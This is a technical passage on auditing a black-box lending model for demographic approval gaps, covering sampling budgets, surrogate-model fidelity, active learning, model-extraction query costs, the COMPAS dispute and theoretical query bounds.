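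Some groups are too small for any such test. If a lender refuses 90% of all applicants, Ferrara and colleagues calculate, a group of fewer than 35 people can never show a statistically significant disadvantage, even if the lender refuses every one of them, because 35 refusals in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a real gap of 0.15 was detectable in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 members, but in only 9% when it had five. The paper advises reporting such groups as unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as which features the model uses. If the files contain 12 members of a subgroup, an auditor with query access can also query all 12 and learn exactly how the lender treats them, though this is weak evidence of how it would treat the next 12.

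The same problem affects larger groups when the audit is too small. If an auditor queries 500 random applicants and about 50 belong to the protected group, the margin of error for the estimated gap is about 0.15, three times a permitted gap of 0.05. If the true approval rates were 62% and 50%, more than six in ten such audits would find no significant difference. An auditor who reported only "no significant gap" would be clearing the lender on almost no evidence, so the report should always include the confidence interval.

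### Sharing queries under a cap

Suppose three auditors, studying ethnicity, sex and age, have 1,000 queries each and pool their answers. The first splits its queries equally between the protected group and everyone else, and these alone give a margin of about 0.062. If the other two draw applicants at random, their 2,000 answers add about 200 protected applicants and 1,800 others. This reduces the first auditor's margin to 0.042, within the tolerance, without any more queries of its own. If the other auditors oversampled women or older applicants, the first has to reweight their answers to match the real population.

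de Vos and colleagues tested pooling on three datasets: 5.9 million US census records, 6,172 criminal-justice records and 1,000 German credit files. They treated the recorded outcomes as the model's answers and repeated each experiment 300 times. With two auditors, each dividing the queries equally between the groups of interest, pooling reduced the average error by 17% to 25%. It made little difference whether they planned their queries together or simply shared the answers afterwards.

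Five auditors who plan together divide the population by all five attributes at once, which makes 32 subgroups, and give each subgroup the same number of queries. In the census experiment, they had 2,500 queries in total, or about 78 per subgroup. Some subgroups contain a large share of the population, so an error in estimating one of these large subgroups has a large effect on the result. When auditors planned together, the error rose after the fifth one joined. When they only shared answers afterwards, the error kept falling, and with five auditors, plain random sampling did about as well as sampling by group.

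## Rebuilding the model, then measuring the copy

Direct sampling uses each answer once, as one term in an average. An auditor who builds a surrogate uses the answers to predict how the lender would treat applicants the auditor never queries, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

### From queries to a plug-in estimate

The auditor first chooses a class of models to fit, such as linear models or decision trees. A simple class needs fewer queries but may be unable to imitate a complicated lending model. The surrogate's inputs should include group membership even if the lender's model doesn't use it. If the lender disadvantages the group through some feature missing from the auditor's data, a surrogate with group membership as an input can still capture part of the difference. *Distill-and-Compare* included race and gender for this reason.

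The auditor then chooses the queries, at random or by some rule, and fits the surrogate to the answers. The auditor uses a second batch of queries to measure *fidelity*, the share of applicants for whom the surrogate gives the same answer as the lender. If the auditor also uses this batch to fit the surrogate or to choose between several surrogates, the measured fidelity will be too high.

Finally, the auditor runs the surrogate on a large sample of applicants from the relevant population and subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's. With a million random applicants, the sampling error of this step is only about 0.003.

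### How the copy's errors reach the gap

Let $q_1$ be the share of the protected group on whom the copy and the lender disagree, and $q_0$ the corresponding share of everyone else. Only applicants on whom they disagree can make the copy's approval rates differ from the lender's. The copy's approval rate is therefore off by at most $q_1$ for the protected group and $q_0$ for everyone else, so the gap between the two rates is off by at most $q_0+q_1$.

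Usually the auditor knows only the overall share of disagreements, $q=(1-p)q_0+p\,q_1$, where $p$ is the protected group's share of applicants. If that group is the smaller one, both weights are at least $p$, so $q\ge p(q_0+q_1)$. Together these steps give

$$|\mu(\hat h)-\mu(h)|\;\le\; q_0+q_1\;\le\;\frac{q}{p}.$$

Yan and Zhang proved this inequality in 2022, and Ajarra and colleagues proved it again in their comparison of auditing with and without reconstruction. For the lender, $p$ is 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires the copy to disagree with the lender's model on at most 0.5% of applicants. Without further information, no looser limit guarantees that tolerance. If there are 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them in the protected group, the limit allows 50 disagreements. If all 50 are protected applicants whom the copy approves and the lender refuses, the copy's estimate of the gap is off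 by exactly 0.05.

The inequality only limits how large the error can be, so it does not support the statement with which Ajarra and colleagues introduce the result, that estimation with reconstruction "always incurs higher error". The actual error is often much smaller than that limit. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that the error in the gap equals the difference between the two groups' average signed errors, where a wrongful approval counts as $+1$ and a wrongful refusal as $-1$. Suppose the copy wrongly approves 6% of each group and wrongly refuses 4%. Both approval rates rise by 0.02, so the gap is exactly right, although fidelity is only 90% and the inequality would allow any error up to 1.

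An auditor cannot rely on errors cancelling, though, because discrimination itself can produce errors that do not. Suppose the lender would approve 62% of applicants both inside and outside the protected group if it used the same cutoff for everyone, but it applies a stricter cutoff to the group and approves only 50% of its members. A copy that misses the stricter cutoff is right about everyone outside the group and wrong about 12% of the people in it. If the group makes up 10% of applicants, the copy's fidelity is 98.8%, yet it shows no gap in approval rates when the true gap is 12 percentage points.

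This can easily happen when the auditor fits the copy to random applicants. Nine in ten of them are outside the protected group, so a fitting method that minimises total mistakes puts little weight on the other tenth. Balagopalan and colleagues measured the problem on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants, using simple models that imitate a complex one to explain it. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Balancing the groups during fitting, or giving more weight to the group with the worst fit, reduced these differences in some settings but did not remove them.

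The auditor should therefore measure fidelity separately in each group, which also takes fewer queries. Suppose the auditor queries the model on 60 fresh applicants from each group and the copy predicts all 120 answers correctly. If $q_0+q_1$ were 0.05 or more, this would happen with probability at most $e^{-60\times 0.05}$, or just under 5%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the plug-in estimate is within tolerance. If applicants were drawn at random from the whole population, the auditor would need about 600 correct predictions for the same confidence.

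However, only a very good copy is likely to pass. A copy that is wrong on 1% of each group has a 30% chance of predicting all 120 answers, and one that is wrong on 0.1% has an 89% chance. An auditor who improves a failed copy needs fresh queries for the next check and has to divide the failure probability between the attempts. The mistakes found in a failed check can still help correct the plug-in estimate.

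### What learning the model costs

The same reasoning shows how many random queries are enough to learn the model. Suppose the auditor knows a class of $N$ candidate models that includes the lender's, queries $n$ random applicants from each group, and keeps only the candidates that match every answer. A candidate whose gap is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ survives with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most $Ne^{-n\varepsilon}$, which is no more than $\delta$ if

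$$n\ge\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

There are fewer than $2^{400}$ different linear rules on 20 yes/no features. At a tolerance of 0.05, the formula therefore gives about 5,600 queries per group, or 11,200 in all, nearly four times the 2,952 that direct sampling needs. But the number of queries needed for learning grows only with $1/\varepsilon$, so learning compares better with direct sampling as the tolerance tightens. At a tolerance of 0.01, learning takes about 56,000 queries and direct sampling 73,800. The formula also covers the worst surviving candidate, and a sensibly fitted model will often need far fewer queries. None of this holds if the lender's model is outside the class.

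*Active learning* reduces the number of queries by choosing which applicants to query. The classic algorithm is CAL, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who published it in 1994. The auditor goes through random applicants one at a time, keeping track of the candidate models that fit all the answers so far. If these candidates all predict the same answer for an applicant, the auditor already knows the answer and skips the query. If their predictions differ, the auditor queries the lender and discards the candidates that were wrong.

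In the lender example, where everyone above some income is approved, the auditor knows after a few answers the lowest income the lender has approved and the highest it has refused. Only applicants between the two are worth querying, and each answer narrows the range. If the auditor goes through 100,000 files in random order and the cutoff lies in the middle, CAL queries about 23 of them on average. Binary search needs slightly fewer, about 17, but CAL also works for classes of models where applicants cannot be sorted in a single order.

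The number of queries CAL saves depends on the *disagreement coefficient*, written $\theta$. For a given target and share $r$, the nearby candidates are those that differ from the target on at most a share $r$ of applicants. The share of applicants on whom at least two nearby candidates disagree is divided by $r$, and $\theta$ is the largest value of this ratio over all possible targets and all $r$ above a chosen minimum. For income cutoffs, the nearby candidates shift the cutoff past at most a share $r$ of applicants in either direction, so they disagree on a share $2r$ and $\theta$ is 2. If the class contains every possible rule, the nearby candidates can each differ from the target on different applicants. Their disagreements together cover all applicants, so $\theta$ is about $1/r$ and CAL has to query every new kind of applicant.

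Yan and Zhang show that a version of CAL needs on the order of $\theta\,\ln N\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ queries if the smaller group's share is treated as a constant. When $\theta$ is small, a tighter tolerance requires few extra queries. An auditor who only wants the gap can stop earlier, once the remaining candidates all give nearly the same value for it.

The experimental evidence for CAL is modest. Yan and Zhang compared it with random queries and with their own algorithm on logistic-regression models, a common kind of linear classifier, trained on records of criminal defendants and of students. They gave each method between 20 and 120 queries and averaged the error in the gap over the models that still fitted the answers. Generally, one of the two active methods beat random queries, but neither active method was better than the other at every budget. All three methods used knowledge of the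 model class, so the comparison does not cover direct sampling.

CAL is also hard to run, because the auditor has to keep track of every surviving candidate. Ajarra and colleagues tried CAL and its variants on three kinds of model and three datasets, and could use them for only one of the nine combinations. CAL also never queries an applicant on whom the candidates agree, so if the class is wrong, the auditor may never see the answers that would reveal the error. The 120 checking queries should therefore be random, however the others are chosen.

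### What copying has cost in practice

Security researchers study the same task as a form of theft, which they call *model extraction*. Their results show roughly how many queries a copy takes. But a thief may only need a model that performs well, while an auditor needs one that reproduces the target's decisions, including its mistakes. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists this agreement with the target, called fidelity, as its own measure, alongside efficiency, which relates a copy's quality to the number of queries.

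A copy's resemblance to its target can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared six ways of copying a language model with 1,000 queries each. The copy whose texts most resembled the target's was not the most accurate on the test tasks, and one of the most accurate copies produced the texts that resembled the target's least.

The results below come from *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, and *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025), a study that copied models built from decision trees. A *counterfactual* is a similar input that would have received a different decision, such as the same applicant with a slightly higher income. A *gradient* is the rate at which the model's score changes with each feature.

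| Target | Each query returns | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income classifier (2020) | Decision and counterfactual | 1,000 | About 93% fidelity |
| Handwritten-digit network (2019) | Label | 1,000 | 95% accuracy |
| The same network (2019) | Gradient | 10 | 95% accuracy |
| Random forests for reoffending (2025), fitted copy | Counterfactual | 3,000 | 98–100% fidelity on test data |
| The same forests (2025), exact method | Closest counterfactual | 74–148 | 100% fidelity |

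How easy a model is to copy depends heavily on how much information each answer contains. For a linear model, a single gradient reveals all the weights. Oksuz and colleagues complain that researchers use the term "black-box" both for services that return only a label and for services that return gradients, although the two differ greatly in how easy they are to copy. An auditor who receives only yes or no from the lender should not base a budget on the last three rows.

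Even 98% fidelity is not enough. If the protected group makes up 10% of applicants, a copy that is wrong about 2% of all applicants could misstate the gap by up to 0.20. At 93% fidelity, the error could be as large as 0.70. These are worst cases, but the auditor cannot rule them out without checking fidelity separately for each group.

Each random forest consisted of 5 to 100 decision trees that vote on the answer. The forests were also easy to copy in one respect, because the data had only five features and therefore relatively few different inputs. The exact method is proven to produce a copy that agrees with the target everywhere, provided the target is built from trees and the service returns the closest counterfactual. An older exact method for single trees (Tramèr and colleagues, 2016) needed orders of magnitude more queries in most of the tests.

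Khouna and colleagues also found that tree-based copies of tree-based models were more faithful than neural networks fitted to the same number of answers. Knowing the target's exact settings, such as the maximum depth of its trees, brought no further benefit. It therefore helps an auditor more to know what type of model the lender uses than how the lender configured it.

The copy's accuracy also depends on the data used for the queries. In one experiment in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the queries came from a distribution that differed markedly from the target's data. The target classified 85.72% of test cases correctly and the copy 34.69%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 51% of cases. The paper still counts this as recovering meaningful behaviour, but a copy that disagrees with the target so often would be useless to an auditor.

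### What two teams inferred about COMPAS

COMPAS, the reoffending score, shows what can go wrong when the auditor cannot choose the queries or see all the inputs. Its developer, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. The score runs from 1 to 10 and draws on 137 items, mostly from a questionnaire. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request. It fitted a regression to them and concluded that black defendants received higher scores after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. For the regression, ProPublica grouped defendants by age as under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45.

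*Distill-and-Compare* copied COMPAS with an additive model, which gives every feature its own curve and adds up the results. This allowed the effect of age to vary from one year of age to the next. The paper then fitted a second model of the same type to whether each defendant actually reoffended, and compared the curves. Both models treated the number of prior offences in much the same way. But the copy assigned more risk to African Americans and women, and less to white defendants and men, than the outcome model did. It also gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, whereas the outcome model gave the youngest defendants the highest.

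The method works when the data are complete. The researchers tested it on a simple published rule for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The copy recovered the rule's three weights and gave the other features a weight of zero.

The copy was much less faithful on COMPAS. The typical error was about 2 points on the ten-point scale, whether the researchers used a linear model, an additive model or a random forest. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. The likely cause was missing inputs. If COMPAS uses informative features that the auditor lacks, the copy and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. Their errors were correlated for COMPAS, but hardly at all for the three other scores in the study.

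In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued that missing inputs make such curves unreliable. If age is correlated with questionnaire answers that the auditor cannot see, the fitted age curve will include part of their effect. They thought an additive model was probably the right form, but they isolated the effect of age differently, by assuming that for most ages the data included someone with the lowest possible risk on every other component. The lowest score at each age then shows the contribution of age alone.

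These lowest scores lie on a curve, although Northpointe's documentation says they should lie on a straight line. Each year of age lowers the raw score behind the ten-point scale by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that. Rudin and colleagues take this curve as evidence against ProPublica's conclusion because, they say, the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's regression actually used age bands, but these can cause a similar problem. On the curve, the raw score falls by about 0.8 between the ages of 25 and 45, yet the regression assigns everyone in that band the same age effect. If one racial group is younger within the band, the regression can attribute to race the higher scores that are due to age.

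Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict what was left. Adding race barely helped; with boosted trees, the typical error fell only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once one accounts for age and criminal history.

The age curve gives a reason to doubt ProPublica's race coefficient, but it does not show how much of that coefficient is due to age. A small improvement in prediction also does not mean that race has a negligible effect. In Rudin and colleagues' linear model, adding race reduced the error from 0.572 to 0.562. If the two groups are equal in size, that reduction corresponds to a difference of at least 0.2 points between otherwise similar people, about the difference that four years of age makes for a young defendant. Rudin and colleagues also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug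 use, and they acknowledge that only Northpointe could verify their hypotheses.

The dispute is over whether COMPAS treats otherwise similar people differently by race, and the answer depends on the assumed form of the model and on what "otherwise similar" includes. Measuring the parity gap does not require fitting a model, because anyone with the Broward County records can count how many people in each group received a high score. But the gap does not show what causes it. Rudin and colleagues point out that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, which compares the groups' error rates.

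### Using the copy again

The auditor can reuse the copy to compute the gap for a new protected attribute or for another city's applicants. Reusing it to estimate robustness is riskier, because a copy that matches the original model on real applicants may not match it on altered ones.

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) reused a copy of COMPAS in this way. The copy predicted which defendants had received a low score, and the paper then checked it against several definitions of discrimination. Given one defendant with a low score and one without, the copy ranked the pair correctly 83% of the time. The mistakes behind the other 17% carry over into each later check, so an auditor who reuses a copy should measure its fidelity again for every new group or population.

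A copy is most useful for finding badly treated subgroups that the auditor did not think of in advance. The lender's 20 yes/no features define 760 subgroups by pairs of answers, such as renters without a car. Sampling each directly would take many queries, but the auditor can run the copy on all 760 without querying the lender's model again and list those with the lowest approval rates.

The subgroups on the list are only suspects, because the copy may be wrong about them. To guarantee an approval rate accurate to within 0.05 for a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants, the copy must be wrong about no more than 0.05% of all applicants. Picking the most extreme of 760 results also tends to select the copy's largest mistakes. The auditor therefore needs to check each suspected subgroup with new queries to the lender, about 385 for an approval rate accurate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

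Fresh queries reveal which subgroups were listed wrongly, but not which were left out. If the copy wrongly approves people in a subgroup that the lender mostly refuses, that subgroup never reaches the list. The smallest subgroups are at the greatest risk because they supply the fewest answers for fitting the copy. An auditor who already has reason to worry about one of them should query the lender's model on its members, whatever the copy predicts.

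## Querying a known model class only until the property is settled

An auditor who learns the lender's whole model may use queries on details that hardly affect the gap. Yan and Zhang avoid this by stopping the queries once every model that still fits the answers has nearly the same gap.

The auditor starts with a hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ that contains the target model. The members of the class that agree with every answer so far form the *version space* $V$. The *property range*, which Yan and Zhang call the $\mu$-diameter, is the spread between the largest and smallest gap among them:

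$$\operatorname{diam}_\mu(V)=\max_{h\in V}\mu(h)-\min_{h\in V}\mu(h).$$

The auditor stops when the largest and smallest gaps in the version space differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, or 0.10 for the lender, and reports their midpoint. If the assumed class contains the lender's model, so does the version space, and the model's gap is certain to be within $\varepsilon$ of the midpoint. To compute the candidates' gaps, the auditor needs a large sample of applicants from each group, but not the lender's decisions on them.

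### A lender with one income threshold

Suppose incomes fall into 100 levels, and the lender approves everyone above some level $k$. The threshold $k$ can be any whole number from 0, where the lender approves everyone, to 100, where it refuses everyone, so there are 101 candidate models. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the protected group is spread evenly over the lower 50 levels and everyone else over the upper 50.

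If $k$ is at most 50, the lender approves everyone outside the protected group and a share $(50-k)/50$ of those inside it, so the gap is $k/50$. If $k$ is above 50, the lender refuses the whole protected group and the gap is $(100-k)/50$. As the threshold increases, the gap rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

Finding the threshold among the 101 candidates takes seven queries, because six yes/no answers can distinguish at most 64. Estimating the gap to within 0.05 takes only five, because halving the candidates five times leaves at most four neighbouring thresholds. Moving the threshold by one level changes the gap by 0.02, so even six neighbouring thresholds have gaps within 0.10 of each other, and the midpoint of their range is within 0.05 of the true gap.

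Four queries are not always enough. Their answers divide the candidates into at most 16 sets, and the auditor needs 17. The thresholds from 45 to 55 can share one set, since all of them give a gap of at least 0.9. The 45 thresholds below that range need eight sets, and so do the 45 above it.

The saving here is only two queries, but it grows as the model includes more detail that doesn't affect the gap. With a million income levels, finding the threshold takes 20 queries, while settling the gap still takes five. The auditor needs no queries if every possible model has the same gap. Suppose the lender approves everyone who has one particular yes/no feature out of 20, and each of the 20 is equally common in both groups. The gap is zero whichever feature the lender uses, so the auditor can skip the five queries needed to identify it.

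### The best possible sequence of queries

How many queries does the auditor need in the worst case? Yan and Zhang answer this with a recursive formula. Let $V[(x,y)]$ be the members of $V$ that give the answer $y$ to applicant $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cost}(V)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\operatorname{diam}_\mu(V)\le 2\varepsilon,\\[2pt] 1+\min_x\max_y \mathrm{Cost}\big(V[(x,y)]\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

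One can read the formula as a game between the auditor and an opponent. The auditor picks the applicant, and the opponent picks the answer that makes the game last longest, provided at least one candidate model still fits all the answers. $\mathrm{Cost}(V)$ is the number of rounds when both play perfectly. In the income example, $\mathrm{Cost}(\mathcal H)$ is 5.

Yan and Zhang's optimal algorithm follows directly:

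1. Start with $V=\mathcal H$.
2. While the property range is above $2\varepsilon$, query the applicant $x$ that minimises the larger of the two possible remaining costs, and discard the candidates that contradict the answer.
3. Report the midpoint of the remaining gaps.

It needs at most $\mathrm{Cost}(\mathcal H)$ queries, and no deterministic method, meaning one that makes no random choices, can guarantee the tolerance with fewer. Suppose a method stops one query earlier. The opponent can answer each query so that the remaining cost falls by at most one, which leaves a cost of at least one. The property range therefore still exceeds $2\varepsilon$, so two candidates whose gaps differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ fit all the answers. The method reports the same number for both, which is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ for at least one of them.

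Yan and Zhang also compare this optimum with CAL and direct sampling. $\mathrm{Cost}(\mathcal H)$ is at most on the order of $\theta\ln|\mathcal H|\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, their bound for CAL, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidates. It is also at most on the order of $\ln|\mathcal H|/\varepsilon^2$, which is the number of queries direct sampling needs, multiplied by $\ln|\mathcal H|$. For linear rules on 20 yes/no features, $\ln|\mathcal H|$ can be as large as 277, so this second bound allows the optimal deterministic method to need far more queries than sampling.

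That can happen, because certainty takes many queries. Suppose the auditor holds the files of 100,000 protected applicants, knows that the lender refuses everyone else, and assumes nothing about how it decides these files. Each unqueried file could be approved or refused, so the property range equals the unqueried share. The auditor has to query 90,000 files to bring it down to 0.10. A random sample of 738 would give the approval rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Yan and Zhang use an example of this kind to show that a randomised method can beat every deterministic one. The extra queries keep the estimate valid even if the lender switches to another model in the class that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries.

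The optimal algorithm is also impractical, because the auditor has to look ahead through all possible sequences of queries and answers to compute how many queries are needed. Yan and Zhang prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can approximate this number even to within a factor of $0.3\ln|\mathcal H|$ in time polynomial in the numbers of candidates and applicants and in $1/\varepsilon$.

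The proof encodes set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. One candidate refuses everyone. Every other candidate represents an item, and each applicant represents the set of candidates that approve them. If the lender's model refuses everyone, the auditor can rule out the other candidates only by querying applicants whose sets together cover all the items. An auditor who could work out the fewest queries needed could therefore solve set cover.

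### Proposing a model and trying to refute it

Yan and Zhang's practical algorithm works with a guess at the lender's model:

1. A learning algorithm proposes a model $\hat h$, based on the lender's answers so far.
2. Without querying the lender, the auditor draws up a list of applicants that would settle the gap if $\hat h$ turned out to be right about all of them. Among the candidates that agree with $\hat h$ on the list so far, the auditor finds the one with the largest gap and the one with the smallest. If the two gaps differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, the auditor adds applicants on whom at least one of these two candidates disagrees with $\hat h$, and searches again.
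3. The auditor queries the lender on the whole list. If $\hat h$ predicted every answer, the gap is settled and the auditor reports the midpoint. If not, the learning algorithm uses the new answers to propose another model.

In the income example, suppose the first guess is a threshold of 40. Two applicants, one at level 38 and one at level 44, are enough to confirm it. If the lender refuses the applicant at 38 and approves the one at 44, the threshold lies between 38 and 43, the gap lies between 0.76 and 0.86, and the auditor reports 0.81. If either answer is different, the guess was wrong, and that answer shows whether it was too high or too low.

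The algorithm builds the list by giving each applicant a small weight and doubling the weights of those who would expose one of the two extreme candidates. An applicant joins the list when their weight passes a random threshold. The algorithm does not look for the shortest list, since that would again mean solving set cover.

Finding the candidate with the largest gap amounts to training a classifier to tell the groups apart. The auditor labels everyone outside the protected group "approve" and everyone in it "refuse", gives the two groups equal total weight, and looks for the model with the lowest weighted error that agrees with $\hat h$ on the list. The property range at the start of an audit therefore depends on how well the models in the class can separate the groups. If no model in the class has a gap above 0.05 in either direction, the auditor can report zero without sending a query.

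For linear models, this training problem is hard in the worst case. Kong and Valiant (2018) point out in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* that, when labels can be arbitrary, it is NP-hard even to tell whether the best linear classifier is 99% accurate or no linear classifier reaches 51%. Yan and Zhang assume a procedure that solves the problem exactly, but approximate it in their experiments. An approximate search may miss the most extreme candidates, in which case the auditor computes too small a range and stops too early. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on how well the search finds those candidates.

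The proven limit on the number of queries is also very loose. Each failed guess teaches the learning algorithm something, and with a suitable one the number of failures is at most $M=\log_2|\mathcal H|$. The total is then at most on the order of

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\mathcal H)\cdot M\cdot\log\frac{|\mathcal H|M}{\delta}\cdot\log|\mathcal X|,$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible applicants and $\delta$ is the chance that the algorithm exceeds this limit. For linear rules on 20 yes/no features, the last three factors multiply to roughly a million.

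The experiments are more encouraging. Yan and Zhang repeated the earlier comparison with CAL and random queries 50 times at each budget. Their algorithm left the smallest property range at every budget on both the defendant and the student data. CAL generally did as well as random queries or better.

A smaller range did not always mean a smaller error, since CAL had the lower average error at some budgets. Yan and Zhang's algorithm chooses queries to eliminate extreme candidates, which may be rare in the version space. Eliminating them helps an auditor who needs a guarantee but may not help one who only wants a good guess. Hartmann and colleagues apply the same search for extremes to language models, using a pair of surrogates.

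### Linear models and normally distributed applicants

For linear models, Yan and Zhang found a simpler method that works if each group's features follow a known normal distribution. A linear model approves applicant $x$ when $\langle a,x\rangle+b\ge 0$, where $a$ lists the weights of the features. The auditor first re-expresses the features within one group so that they are uncorrelated and count standard deviations from the group's average. The model is still linear in the new units, and the group's approval rate is

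$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\lVert a\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The size of $b/\lVert a\rVert$ is the distance $r$ from the group's average applicant to the boundary between approval and refusal. The auditor needs only this one number for each group, plus the lender's decision on the average applicant, which takes one query.

The auditor cannot measure $r$ directly without knowing in which direction the boundary lies, but can measure the distance to the boundary along each feature. Starting from the average applicant, the auditor changes one feature at a time and uses binary search to find the value $m_i$ at which the decision flips. These distances then give

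$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/m_i^2}}.$$

Suppose there are two features and the lender refuses the average applicant. If raising the first feature alone by 0.75 standard deviations is just enough for approval, and so is raising the second alone by 1, then $r=0.6$ and the lender approves $\Phi(-0.6)$, or about 27%, of the group.

Features with little weight have a very distant crossing point or none. Yan and Zhang prove that the auditor can ignore any feature that does not change the decision within a large distance $\beta$, because all such features together barely affect $r$. The auditor makes up to four test queries on each feature, then runs the binary search, and repeats everything for the second group. Each approval rate must be accurate to within $\varepsilon/2$. The table gives the resulting worst-case totals.

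| Features | Tolerance | Search along each feature | Direct sampling, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | about 1,080 | 2,952 |
| 20 | 0.01 | about 1,240 | 73,800 |
| 200 | 0.05 | about 14,000 | 2,952 |
| 200 | 0.01 | about 15,600 | 73,800 |

Tightening the tolerance adds only a few steps to each binary search, but adding features requires more searches. At a tolerance of 0.05, the method needs fewer queries than direct sampling for up to about 50 features, or about 27 if the auditor uses the normal approximation to choose the sample size. Because the auditor searches within each group separately, the method also works if the lender applies a different linear rule to each group.

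The figures assume normally distributed features, so they do not apply to a lender with 20 yes/no features. Even with continuous features, many of the queries are unrealistic. With 20 features and a tolerance of 0.05, the first test on each feature uses a value 12 standard deviations from the average, and $\beta$ is about 60,000. No application form would accept an income that extreme, and a lender that caps extreme values would not respond to it linearly.

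Querying only realistic values can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the lender refuses the average applicant, and raising any one of 20 features by 4 standard deviations would be just enough to change that. Then $r$ is $4/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.89, and the lender approves 19% of the group. An auditor who changes one feature at a time, and never goes beyond 3 standard deviations, sees only refusals and concludes that the lender approves almost nobody. Changing several features at once would reveal the approvals, but Yan and Zhang's formula uses crossing points along single features.

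The auditor also learns far more than the gap from this method. The crossing points show how large each important weight is relative to $b$, so an auditor who finishes the search can predict nearly all the lender's decisions and has in effect learned the model. Yan and Zhang show that any method in this setting needs at least on the order of $\min(d,1/\varepsilon^2)$ queries in the worst case, where $d$ is the number of features. Up to logarithmic factors, the auditor therefore cannot do better than to learn the model or sample directly, whichever takes fewer queries.

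### When knowing the class no longer helps

Yan and Zhang prove a similar limit for classes in general, using the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a class is. The VC dimension is the largest number $d$ of applicants for whom the class contains every possible pattern of approvals and refusals. Income thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. Linear rules on 20 features have a VC dimension of 21.

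The theorem covers every class with a VC dimension of at least 1,600 and every tolerance of at most 1/40. If a method uses fewer than on the order of

$$\min\!\left(d,\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

queries, then for some input distribution and some model in the class, its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability above 1/8. This holds even if the method makes random choices and picks each query in light of earlier answers.

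The proof resembles the earlier argument about a lender that decides by tossing coins. For some set of $d$ applicants, the class allows every combination of answers, so a lender could decide those applications by coin toss and still be in the class. If the population consists of these $d$ applicants, the auditor learns nothing about the unqueried ones from knowing the class. The auditor can then either query a fixed share of the $d$ applicants or estimate the average from a random sample.

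Direct sampling is therefore close to the best possible method, in the worst case, when $d$ is much larger than $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 400 at a tolerance of 0.05 and 10,000 at 0.01. When $d$ is smaller, knowing the class might help, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Large neural networks usually have a VC dimension far above both figures, so an auditor gains little from knowing only that the lender uses a large neural network.

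The theorem is a weak planning tool. It does not cover the lender's tolerance of 0.05 or linear rules on 20 features. Its constants are also so small that, at a tolerance of 0.01 and a VC dimension of 10,000 or more, the proof rules out only methods that use about four queries or fewer. The theorem establishes how the required number of queries grows, and only for the least favourable population. Real applicants may be much easier to audit than the $d$ unrestricted ones in the proof.

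### Testing and verifying without learning

In an early paper on property testing, *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (1998), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron called learning a function an "over-kill" when the goal is only to find out whether it has some property. Their tester must accept every function that has the property and reject every function that differs from all of these on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. It may accept or reject any other function.

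This leeway can greatly reduce the number of queries. A network of $N$ points is bipartite if one can divide the points into two sets so that every link runs between the sets. Goldreich and colleagues test this by asking whether particular pairs of points are linked. The number of queries depends on $\varepsilon$ but not on $N$, and is far smaller than the number needed to learn the network.

Testing can also be harder than learning, because a tester has to handle targets outside the class, while a learner may assume the target belongs to it. If a learner always returns a member of the class, checking its output on a few fresh examples turns the learner into a tester. But some learners succeed only by returning models from a larger class. Goldreich and colleagues prove, under a standard complexity assumption, that some classes with efficient learners of this kind have no efficient tester.

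An auditor could in principle estimate the gap with such tests by dividing its possible values into slices of width $\varepsilon$ and testing, for each slice, whether the lender's model is among the candidates whose gap falls in that slice. Yan and Zhang pointed out this connection but knew of no testers that could do this.

Kong and Valiant estimate how well the best linear model would fit when there is too little data to find that model. In their simplest setting, the $d$ features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Finding the best linear model takes on the order of $d$ labelled examples, but estimating how much of the variation it would explain takes only on the order of $\sqrt d$.

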